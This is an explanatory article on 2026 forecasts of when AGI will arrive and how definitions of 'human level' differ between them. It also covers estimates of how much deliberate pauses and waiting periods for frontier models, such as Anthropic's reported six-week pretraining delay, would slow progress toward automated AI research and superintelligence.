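
Some forecasts give AGI a high chance of arriving in the next few years and spread the remaining probability over decades, because if the current build-out of computing power isn't enough, the next equally large increase will take much longer. Forecasters who think better methods matter more than chips expect less of a slowdown, but new methods have so far come while compute was growing rapidly.

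### What counts as human level

Forecasts made in the same year can look more contradictory than they are:

| Forecast from 2026 | What has to arrive | When |
|---|---|---|
| Shane Legg, November | AI that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do | 65% chance before 2028 |
| Demis Hassabis, October | The full range of human cognitive abilities | within two to three years |
| Lifland and colleagues, November | AI better than top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 35% to 65% chance before 2028 |
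| Forecasting Research Institute's panel, spring | AI better than the top 10% of experts at 90% of non-physical work, at limited cost | median of 2050 |

Digg reported Legg's figure, a provisional estimate, in *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*. For more than a decade he has put the midpoint of his forecast at around 2028, originally because of the growth in computing power. In an earlier interview covered by The Decoder, he said he expected full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI, which would put it in the early 2030s. Hassabis's standard for AGI is close to Legg's full AGI, so the two DeepMind co-founders' forecasts differ by several years.

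Different definitions can't fully explain why the dates in the table vary. Lifland and colleagues use a standard at least as demanding as the panel's, apart from the limit on cost, yet their date is more than twenty years earlier. The panel answered before METR's report came out, but that report alone is unlikely to account for such a large gap.

Some forecasts don't define what they predict. The *State of AI Report 2026*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, ends its predictions with "AGI 2027", and Lee points out that nobody can score this prediction. Benaich does grade his predictions each year. Of the ten he made in 2025, he counted two as correct, five partly correct and three wrong.

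Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, think a date for AGI would be little help in predicting when life will change. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that people and organisations will determine the pace of AI's effects. For example, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials would still take years. They want to study how regulators could make testing faster.

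They also doubt that AI research is close to automation, because they see a "growing chasm" between tasks that a program can check and open-ended ones. They had frontier agents do open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers firmly rejected the resulting papers. They take recursive self-improvement seriously and plan to repeat the test with newer models. They will have to change their view of AI capabilities if the agents begin to pass, but clinical trials will take just as long.

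### Delay on purpose

The AI Futures Project's dates assume that companies go as fast as they technically can. That assumption weakened in the autumn. In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work could keep up. According to Parekh (2026) in *AI*, Anthropic announced on 30 November that it had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one. Amodei wants a law requiring all frontier developers to wait 60 to 90 days.

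Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated what these steps would do:

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait for every new model | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | about 2 months | about 3.5 to 5 months |

In the model, the six-week pause in pretraining delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. The delay is so short because staff and their AI assistants keep finding better methods during the pause, and the next training run can use all of them.

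A waiting period does more because it slows the research itself. Researchers keep working with the model from two months ago, and this handicap grows as models improve faster, so the delays add up. Using the same group's forecasting model, *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) found that a 60-day wait delays superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. Amodei had hoped that slowing down might gain a year or two.

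All these figures are based on the assumption that AI is driving most of the speed-up. If Tadepalli is right that it contributes much less, a waiting period would delay progress by less, but there would also be more time to begin with. A longer delay would require limits on research as well as on the use of new models. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that in July the AI Futures Project proposed that governments and companies delay superintelligence until 2040, partly by slowing research. Lifland thinks a slowdown of many years would need an agreement with China, because the American lead is much shorter.
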